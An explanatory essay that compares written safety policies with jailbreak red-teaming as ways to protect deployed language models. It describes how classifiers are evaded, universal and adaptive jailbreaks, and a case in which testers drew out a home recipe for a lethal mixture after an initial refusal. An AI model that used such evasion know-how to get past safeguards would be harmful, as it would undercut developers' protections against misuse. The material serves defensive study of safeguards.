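# General safety policies or case-by-case jailbreak testing: which better protects deployed language models from misuse

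## How general policies and jailbreak testing work around a deployed model

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for anyone who opens an account. Some of these abilities are dangerous, since a model that can find a security flaw for an engineer to fix can also find it for a thief. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of misuse from malfunction, where a model goes wrong without anyone intending it.

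Developers try to prevent misuse in two ways. The first is to write general policies, which are rules about whole categories of use, and build safeguards, the technical measures that enforce those rules. The second is to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its failures is called red-teaming. The leading developers do some of both, so most of the disagreement is about how much to rely on each.

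### What happens to a request

A question typed into a chatbot passes through several systems besides the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines a plausible arrangement for a hypothetical developer, and the systems at Anthropic and OpenAI closely resemble it.

The hypothetical developer first checks customers' identities, so that someone it has banned will struggle to come back under another name. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include identity verification and a Cyber Verification Program. The model's behavior can also depend on the account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the protections around its GPT-6 Astra model, the model refuses a wider range of computer security help to accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk.

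An input filter comes next. It is usually a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. If they block a request, a less capable Claude model may answer instead.

Requests that pass the filter reach the model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain things. Usually, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that rates well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this training as only a first line of defence, not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and separate input and output monitors as standard for the most advanced models. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its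 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, another layer would still need to catch about one request in twelve.

An output filter then checks the answer before the user sees it. In the arrangement that Clymer and colleagues describe, this classifier reads the request and the answer together. The second check is meant to catch requests that look innocent until the model answers them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested one design in which an input classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful behaviours as safe and passed them to the model with no further defence. Those 116 made up 39% of the behaviours and 73% of the successful attacks.

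Monitoring continues after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries account by account, which can expose an automated influence campaign whose messages look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that when a filter fires on a biological topic, the system blocks the response and starts an automated review, with a human review if necessary. OpenAI may ban the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A ban can prevent further answers but cannot take back one that the user has already read.

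This approach is called defence in depth. It layers several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. If an input filter and an output filter each independently missed one harmful request in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. But independence is a strong assumption, because filters trained on the same examples tend to miss the same things. The second filter then adds much less protection than it would if its misses were independent.

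### Three things people call a policy

The word "policy" turns up all over this machinery and means different things in different places.

Most users encounter a general policy as the usage rules they accept when they sign up for a company's product. OpenAI forbids customers from compromising or breaching other people's systems. Anthropic has banned creating or distributing malware, but has exempted security work that the system's owner authorises. Companies revise these rules as they see how people misuse their products. For example, Anthropic (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks after its threat reports had shown the potential for them.

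A policy can also be a behavioural rule that a developer trains into a model or a classifier. The rule has to be far more detailed than the terms of service, because the system must apply it to requests nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the job as teaching a classifier what is in and out of scope. The classifier may miss harmful content, or it may flag legitimate requests, which is called over-blocking.

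Usage rules and behavioural rules can conflict, even within one company. Anthropic's exemption for authorised security work would cover a consultant whom a bank has hired to break into its network. Yet Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block this kind of work, known as penetration testing, until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. The consultant would therefore be refused help with work that the usage rules allow. The contract that makes the request legitimate isn't in the text the classifier checks.

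Laws and company safety frameworks bind the developer, not the user. A safety framework sets out what tests a company will run and what protections it will add as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had met its framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Governments can act more bluntly, as the United States did in June 2026 when it placed export controls on Fable 5.

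Written policies don't protect anyone until a safeguard enforces them, because someone planning extortion will ignore the terms of service. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to rewrite a sentence such as "users may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks" as a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so, and to specify which attackers the safeguards must stop. The requirement makes the developer responsible for preventing misuse, and a tester can show when the safeguards fail to meet it.

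### The testing cycle

Jailbreak testers first decide which misuse to try to elicit. In the method Clymer and colleagues describe, specialists in the relevant danger write a set of harmful requests that represents the realistic routes to harm. This choice matters because much odd behaviour is not worth testing for. Anthropic, for instance, does not treat getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a security risk, since the company publishes the prompt anyway.

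Testers then search for ways past the safeguards. They may be employees, contractors, government specialists or members of the public working for a reward (a "bug bounty"), and they increasingly use automated tools. Their findings need confirming, because a model can sound cooperative and still produce something useless. Clymer and colleagues propose grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for help as good as the same model gives with its safeguards removed.

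Testers repeat the attempt to measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden output. This rate is easy to misread because a developer can honestly report it either per try or over several tries. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking. If the tries were independent, that would correspond to a success rate of about 7% per try.

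Success rates also help separate broad failures from small ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one behaviour. Developers weigh breadth when grading severity, along with how easily attackers could find and use the technique and how much uplift (help beyond their existing tools) it gives them.

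When testing finds a failure, the developer fixes it and tests again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this process in unusual detail. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. The exchange produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers.

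A fix can address much more than the failure that prompted it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that after government testers found a universal jailbreak in one of the company's systems, Anthropic rebuilt the safeguard's architecture to address the whole class of weakness. Retesting should also include earlier jailbreaks, since a change that fixes one weakness can reintroduce another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and running new rounds of automated attacks.

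Test results depend on whether testing happens before release or on the live system. Before release, a developer can give testers advantages that no criminal has. OpenAI showed UK AISI the internal reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off account bans. Testers find more failures per hour that way, but the result leaves out the protection that bans provide. OpenAI says that by the end of the exercise, building a universal attack set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing. To correct for this, Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep their accounts, but that each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds to their recorded hours the time it would take to get back in.

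Once deployed, a model faces a larger and more varied group of users, and that group keeps growing. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore keeps testing after release and monitors social media and black markets for new jailbreak techniques. If the estimated risk approaches a preset limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

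Testers also choose between a fixed set of prompts and an attacker who adapts to the target's responses. A fixed set takes few resources to run and allows a fair comparison between models. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out of their first leaderboard and found no universal jailbreak in either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that drew help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be right because a fixed test covers only the attacks in it.

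### One rule, from sentence to repair

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Anthropic's usage rules have banned making ransomware, and Anthropic includes this among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block.

To enforce such a ban, a developer needs examples. It can collect or generate many requests for ransomware, then pair them with refusals to train the model and label them as forbidden to train the filter. It also needs examples of permitted requests, because a filter trained only on forbidden ones might react to little more than the word "ransomware". Anthropic counts responding to an attack and taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, so a hospital technician trying to find out what has locked the hospital's files ought to get help.

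Suppose a tester now finds a request that gets past both the model's training and the filter. The developer repeats the request and checks, on an isolated machine, whether the resulting program encrypts anything. The developer then tries the same technique on other kinds of malware and checks whether an older model or a public website would have supplied the same code, in which case the attacker has gained little. If the failure is serious, the developer adds the request and a range of variations to the training data for both the model and the filter. The developer then retests the original request, along with variations held back from training and a batch of ordinary questions like the technician's.

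Without ordinary questions, a test would not show how often a safeguard flags harmless requests. After outside researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

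By this point the two approaches overlap. The tester used the ban to decide what to look for, and the tester's discovery became another example of what the ban covers. So hardly anyone proposes using one approach without the other, and the dispute is over how to spend additional time or money on safety. A developer could state a rule better and train systems to apply it, hoping to cover requests that nobody has tried yet. It could search for the next specific failure, on the view that nobody knows where a rule fails until someone attacks it. Or it could invest outside the model, in account checks and monitoring or in hardening the computers and infrastructure that attackers would target.

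The dispute is also about which evidence should decide whether a model stays available. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks what developers should measure and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. One possible answer is that a single confirmed jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model. Another is to judge the whole system by considering how much effort an attacker needs, what the attacker gains, and how quickly the developer can respond. Anthropic wrote that in June 2026 developers had no agreed standard for which findings to treat as most urgent, and governments had none for when to act.

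## The case for general safety policies

Advocates of general policies argue that someone who wants help making a nerve agent can ask in any language or style and can spread the request over many messages, so no developer could list every version in advance. The help itself falls into far fewer categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up production. A safeguard that has learned these categories might stop a prompt nobody has tried, while one that has learned past attacks may stop only those and similar ones.

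Experiments give this argument some support. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to refuse a set of 3,725 known attacks. All three then resisted existing bomb-making jailbreaks and automatically generated ones that resembled the training examples. But when the researchers wrote a new kind of request by hand, the three versions gave lethal bomb-making help in 10%, 50% and 60% of tries. The original model had helped every time, so the training gave only limited protection against the new requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that when Anthropic trained a model to refuse attacks that had already succeeded, the refusals did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code.

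Rules also settle what counts as a failure. Suppose a tester gets a model to explain why two cleaning products are dangerous together. Whether that is a jailbreak or household safety advice depends on what the developer meant to forbid, and the tester can't tell until someone writes it down. Wang and colleagues had to work hard to define even a single ban, on helping a user make a bomb. Under their definition, an answer broke the ban only if it gave accurate, specific detail that went well beyond Wikipedia's basic description and wasn't already in the user's prompt. The result also had to be enough for a middle-school student to build a lethal device.

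### One narrow ban

Wang and colleagues chose this narrow, carefully defined ban because it should be an easy case for the policy approach. Every defence they tested still failed in some cases. Seven leading models of the time, all with ordinary safety training, complied with a hand-tuned request at least 20% of the time. Safety classifiers did well against known jailbreaks, but each failed against at least one attack designed to evade classifiers. The researchers' own classifier outperformed the others on most tests, but one of 321 known jailbreaks consistently got past it.

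The researchers set a severe standard. They counted a model as broken if any attack succeeded, and a classifier as broken if catching every successful attack would have meant refusing more than 5% of ordinary requests. They also assumed that attackers could read the classifiers' instructions, which real attackers usually can't. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a rule becomes enforceable once it is narrow and clear enough. Under attack, software could not reliably apply a definition that people could. Wang and colleagues used human judges because, if an automated judge were good enough to grade the test, a developer could install it as the filter and score perfectly.

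They blamed their classifier's failure on the limits of hand-written instructions and suggested training it on examples instead. Three of them were among the Anthropic researchers who published such a system a month later.

### From a written list to a filter

Anthropic calls the system Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list, in plain English, of content the filter should block and content it should allow. Sharma and colleagues print the one they wrote for chemical weapons. The blocked content covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals, and evading the controls on buying them. The list of allowed content is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and high-school laboratory work. It also includes crimes such as counterfeiting money, because this filter was meant only for chemical weapons.

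The researchers turned this list into training examples. A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests under every heading, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals. Software then multiplied the examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Finally, the researchers added ordinary harmless requests from outside contractors.

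They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the result. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops there. The training reflects this. In its later stages the classifier's prediction at token *t* is the highest estimate so far:

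p(t) = max over s ≤ t of σ(z(s))

Here z(s) is the raw score at token s, and σ converts a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum matches actual use, because the system can't restore an answer after cutting it off. The system can still cut an answer off too late. Sharma and colleagues examined the truncated answers from 10,000 attempted jailbreaks and found that 117 already contained harmful information.

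Someone also has to choose the threshold, and the researchers set it to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping wrongly blocked ordinary requests under fixed limits. The allowed list therefore affects security too, because a classifier that confuses cookery with weapons chemistry needs a lenient threshold to stay within those limits, and a lenient threshold lets more attacks through. Classifiers trained without examples from the allowed list were much less robust, and restoring those examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

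The developer can change what the filter blocks by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining. Nobody has to collect examples by hand, and one added line yields examples in every language and style that the software can produce. The Anthropic researchers also added categories of allowed content that an earlier version had tended to block. A chemist or a lawyer can read the list and object to it, which would be much harder with the classifier's numerical weights.

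### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested two versions of the system. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and estimate that 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a technique that got all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unfit for release.

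The second version used smaller classifiers, the chemical-weapons list and a much longer set of allowed topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary, reports that researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real users' conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

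Sharma and colleagues tested their system on 5,681 held-out attempts, built with techniques they hadn't used to generate more training examples, and it blocked more than 95% of them. This is the most direct evidence that a filter trained from a list of categories can stop prompts unlike those it has seen. However, the test prompts were fixed, while a human attacker would adjust to the filter.

Anthropic tested its classifiers publicly in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, spending an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000. The contest was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once from an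 automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have updated them on a live service.

Supporters of the approach don't think one successful jailbreak refutes it. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, as saying that no security system is perfect and that what matters is how much effort an attack takes. He said that requiring enough effort "deters a lot of people".

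The programmer Simon Willison objected to what Anthropic had chosen to count. A jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps, Willison argued, and the bounty programme had been designed around universal ones. Sharma and colleagues offer a reply in the form of a small calculation. Suppose a weapon takes N steps and the attacker must get every step right. With an unprotected model, the attacker succeeds at each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers, going by their most successful tester, the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail the other 40%, and partial detail leads to success only half the time. The chance per step is then

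0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

A per-step probability of 0.95 compounds to about 8% over 50 steps, while 0.77 compounds to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues simulated the same model and estimated a typical reduction by a factor of 100,000.

The calculation depends heavily on the number of steps. With five steps, the attacker's chances fall only from 77% to 27%. The calculation also assumes that each step is independent, but the researchers acknowledge that a real attacker whose first attempt fails can come back and ask why. So the reply works best for long, difficult projects such as making a chemical weapon. Willison's objection is stronger where a single good answer is enough to cause most of the harm.

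### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They explain that further attacks had exposed a weakness in the first design. One classifier saw the question and the other saw the answer, but some answers look harmless without the question. A better list would not have solved this. The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads both sides together.

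This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for savings. They first put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one, so that the expensive one examined only about a tenth of the traffic. Then they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside Claude itself:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

ψ stands for the model's internal activations at a given point in the conversation, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. Claude has to compute ψ anyway to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. In the final system it reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. The two scores are then combined, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The errors of the probe and the external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, and the combination beat either one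 alone.

| System | Serious flaws found | Red-team queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

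Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw, defined as an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

The two-stage version clearly uses less compute, which matters because it makes running the filter on everything practical. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four serious flaws. If the queries were independent, one or none would turn up about 12% of the time even with no gain in robustness. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but that expert attackers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

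All of this work involved more than writing rules. The training examples imitated known jailbreaks, and attackers exposed the weakness that led to the redesign. One bounty report even uncovered a programming error, unrelated to the list or the classifiers, that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Policy advocates can accept all this and still point out that Anthropic responded to the attacks by changing how the filter read every conversation, which protects against more than the prompts its testers had found.

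### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

A written rule can be applied through a filter, which leaves the model's own behaviour unchanged, or by training the model on the rule. In conventional safety training, the model has to infer the rule from ratings of its answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) instead describes teaching the company's o-series models the text of its safety specifications, so that they can reason about the relevant passage before answering.

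*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps of deliberative alignment. A capable reasoning model receives a prompt together with the policy that covers it, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model scores the results, and the developer discards the poor ones. The developer then deletes the policy from each remaining example and trains the target model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone. The target model therefore has to recall the policy itself, so the developer doesn't need to include a long policy document with every request. According to the AI safety educators at BlueDot, a judge model later scores new answers against the policy, and training rewards the ones that comply.

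OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Deliberative Alignment*, reports that the method made models harder to jailbreak and reduced needless refusals. These aims usually conflict, since the easiest way to resist attacks is to refuse more. The paper also reports that the models handled unfamiliar kinds of prompts better, as expected if the coverage argument is right.

Anthropic also trains Claude from written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Smaller groups have copied the general approach. *STAR-1* (2025) drew on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write an objective and rules for each of eight categories of harm, then used these objectives and rules to generate about a thousand training examples. Models trained on the examples improved by an average of 40% across four safety benchmarks and lost about 1% of their reasoning ability.

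Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small open models on the reasoning of seven stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but kept some of their original unsafe behaviour, and a more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The researchers then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe. A model like this can apply the rule correctly on one try and break it on another, so an attacker may succeed by asking again.

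Comparing the internal states of the original and safety-trained models traced the unsafe answers to the original model. The two states were more alike when the answer was unsafe, as if the safety training had not worked there. Choosing the one of eight answers for which the states were least alike cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but also lowered scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics by roughly a tenth.

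The student models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. They were also imitating another model's reasoning, while OpenAI's original method could use a model's own reasoning. The weakness may therefore be milder in the largest systems, but OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that trained refusal is not enough on its own there either.

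In 2025, classifiers prevented far more harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than conventional safety training did. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. A version of the model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and conventional safety training reduced this only to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison is rough because the attackers had written these prompts to beat the classifiers and the trained model together. It also predates much of the recent progress in training.

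### Vague edges

Both routes assume that the rule makes clear what to do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two legitimate values, and put them to twelve leading models. The models' responses diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

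Some of the trouble came from conflicts between the rules. In its published specification, OpenAI told its models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous help. When a request had a plausible research use and some potential for harm, a model could break the first principle by refusing or the second by answering. All five OpenAI models broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most with one another, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least.

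Three AI judges also disagreed when Zhang and colleagues gave them the full specification and asked them to grade the same 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a standard scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When a user asked how banks assess loans, one judge approved the answer because it was plainly educational, while another failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

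This is a problem for the policy approach because developers use AI judges to train models on their rules. If the judges apply a rule differently from one another, the model learns an inconsistent version of it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that when principles conflict or are too vague, the outcome depends on human annotators and training algorithms. Much of the policy in practice then comes from them, and the people who wrote the document may never learn what was decided.

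One good reply is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for conflicts. Their requests were mostly about competing values in business, politics and personal life, and few involved serious biological or chemical dangers because the models generating the requests often refused to write them. Another is that a policy can be vague about borderline cases and still be clear about the worst ones, which Anthropic's classifiers targeted. For example, classifying instructions for producing a nerve agent doesn't require a subtle reading of "good intentions". This second reply is weaker for computer security, where an attacker and a defender may send the same request word for word.

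Developers can also find vague wording and fix it. Zhang and colleagues use disagreement among models to identify principles that need a tighter definition or another example. A developer can run that check on a draft rule before training anything on it. The check would not show whether the finished safeguard could withstand an attack, but fixing the wording would prevent some failures that training could not fix.

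### Rules for one application

Some of the vagueness comes from asking one document to govern every use of a model. A travel assistant and a chatbot for children should answer the same question differently, and a rule that must suit both will be loose. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) argue in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* that each organisation should write its own policy. They also warn that people will interpret free-form policies differently, so nobody can reliably enforce or test them.

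The alternative developed at IBM is a structured form. For each risk, the organisation lists what a reply may and must not contain. It also chooses how the application should decline, for instance with a flat refusal or a polite change of subject, and names an error code to record when a reply breaks the policy. A version number lets auditors see which rule was in force at a given time. Software can then generate training and test examples from the form, much as Anthropic's software does from its constitution. This is useful for rules that no public dataset covers, such as how a company's chatbot should discuss competitors.

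A model with a narrow purpose is also easier to protect. A travel assistant can refuse every question about chemical synthesis and inconvenience almost nobody, so its developer can set a far stricter threshold than Anthropic could for Claude. But attackers choose which model to ask, and someone looking for help with a weapon has no reason to try the travel assistant when a general-purpose model is available. The general-purpose model has to apply the same rules to chemistry students and weapon-makers.

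## The case for finding and fixing specific failures

A general policy describes what a developer intends. The developer can train a model on it and build a filter around it, but still not know whether either will hold against a determined user. A working jailbreak proves that there is a gap in at least one case. Engineers can then use the prompt to trace which safeguard failed and develop a fix.

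The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such discovery at UK AISI. Testers asked an AI system, which the reporters agreed not to name, how to make a lethal mixture, and it refused. They kept attacking, and eventually it listed the materials and equipment and gave a step-by-step recipe for making it at home. Anyone who had stopped testing at the first refusal would have concluded that the rule was working.

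According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, protection can be uneven even within one category of misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Testing specific requests can reveal these gaps, which a developer could miss even after rewriting the rule for that category many times.

Much of the evidence for finding and fixing specific failures comes from defences that failed. In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued that jailbreaks result from the way developers train models rather than from isolated slips. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how researchers broke 12 published defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They evidently judged their own work poorly, and a developer who writes a policy and then checks the safeguards in-house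 may do no better.

### Who makes the case, and how strongly

The firmest statement of this case comes from UK AISI, which writes in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) that the most effective way it has found to make safeguards robust is "to repeatedly try to break them". Rich Barton-Cooper, an experienced red-teamer, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue in AI Frontiers that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it and should treat each one as urgent. They credit developers with significant progress on safeguards, but think it will help only if someone reports and fixes the failures that still get through. All these people work on finding jailbreaks, so they have an interest in others valuing the work, but they have also seen more safeguards fail than almost anyone else.

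Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) went further in *Rapid Response*, proposing quick repair as an alternative to seeking a defence that never fails. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, and that a decade of similar work on image recognition had brought little progress. But they too warned that quick repair alone might be inadequate where a single answer could do great harm.

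Testers need rules to know what to look for, so it would be hard to argue that a developer should write no general rules and simply fix whatever testers find. Nobody seems to defend this strongest form of the view. For the 2025 tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, along with versions of the model that had some protections removed. UK AISI credits improvements in some safeguards to greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks, and to OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, both of which start from written rules.

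Some researchers work on both approaches. Alwin Peng, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, for example, contributed to both *Rapid Response* and *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Supporters of case-by-case testing argue that once a reasonable set of rules exists, the next month of work should go into trying to break the safeguards.

### What a filter can learn from one jailbreak

Prioritizing specific failures makes sense only if the fixes also block attacks that nobody has seen yet. If a developer blocks only the exact prompt that a tester reported, the fix achieves almost nothing, because the next attacker can change a few words and get through. A useful fix has to cover a whole family of attacks, even though the developer may have caught only one or two of them.

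Peng and colleagues tested a way of doing this. They took six known families of jailbreak and showed the defender a few successful examples of each, or only one in the hardest version. Another AI model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per family, keeping the style of the example prompts but changing the forbidden subject. The researchers retrained the filter that reads incoming prompts on a mix of these imitations and ordinary harmless requests.

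The imitations matter because a filter trained on one jailbreak about explosives may just become more likely to block anything about explosives. If the training examples apply the same technique to many forbidden subjects, the filter can't distinguish jailbreaks from harmless requests very well by subject, so it has to learn to detect the technique.

Peng and colleagues then tried two kinds of new attack. Familiar attacks used the same technique on harmful requests that weren't in the training set. Unfamiliar attacks used a modified technique, as an attacker might after the first version stopped working. One example per family cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unfamiliar ones, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models.

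Attackers kept 0.4% of their original success with the familiar technique and 6.4% with a modified one. Both results look excellent, but the second share is about 16 times as large as the first.

The researchers also tried a cruder repair, in which they had a model write text patterns and blocked any prompt that matched them. After one example per family, this cut successful attacks of familiar kinds more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effectiveness than the retrained filter when the technique changed. The imitations also made a large difference to the retrained filter. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% succeeded without the imitations and about 1.3% with the full set.

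Peng and colleagues set the retrained filter's threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, to keep it from achieving this by blocking far more of everything. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but they acknowledge that the test may overstate the filter's performance because it was trained partly on harmless requests from the same collection.

A more serious limitation is that the "unfamiliar" attacks were still variants of attacks the defender had caught. In a harder test, the bomb-making experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on thousands of known attacks gave only limited protection against a new kind of request. The two experiments used different models and repairs, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, a fix seems to protect fairly well against variants of the attack that prompted it, and much less against other kinds of attack.

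### The conditions for quick repair

Someone also has to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a defender could recognise a harmful answer after the model had sent it, even if checking every answer beforehand was too slow or expensive. That is realistic for a large company with good monitoring, but the first attacker and anyone else who uses the technique before the repair will still get harmful answers.

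Quick repair works well when each answer does little damage, or when the attacker must come back many times over weeks and will probably run into the fix before finishing. It works poorly when a single answer is dangerous on its own. Peng and colleagues add two conditions that would help defenders, though defenders can't count on either. Most people who find jailbreaks may be well-meaning and use the same methods as criminals, or attackers may tend to try a new technique on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before they try it on something dangerous.

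More capable models also make any delay in fixing a jailbreak more harmful. OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's pre-release tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that the newer model could attack at least small, poorly defended networks to which it already had access. If a jailbreak unlocks that ability and takes three days to fix, an attacker can do far more in that time than with an older chatbot that only answers questions.

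### Later evidence that fixes carry over

Research since 2024 has shown more clearly that filters miss unfamiliar jailbreaks than how to fix this. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, an openly available filter made by Meta, was 20% to 60% less successful at stopping kinds of jailbreaks missing from its training. The paper proposes a filter that detects prompts unlike those it has seen and updates itself on them. But this filter can't update on a new jailbreak that it mistakes for an ordinary request, and each update may make it worse at stopping older attacks.

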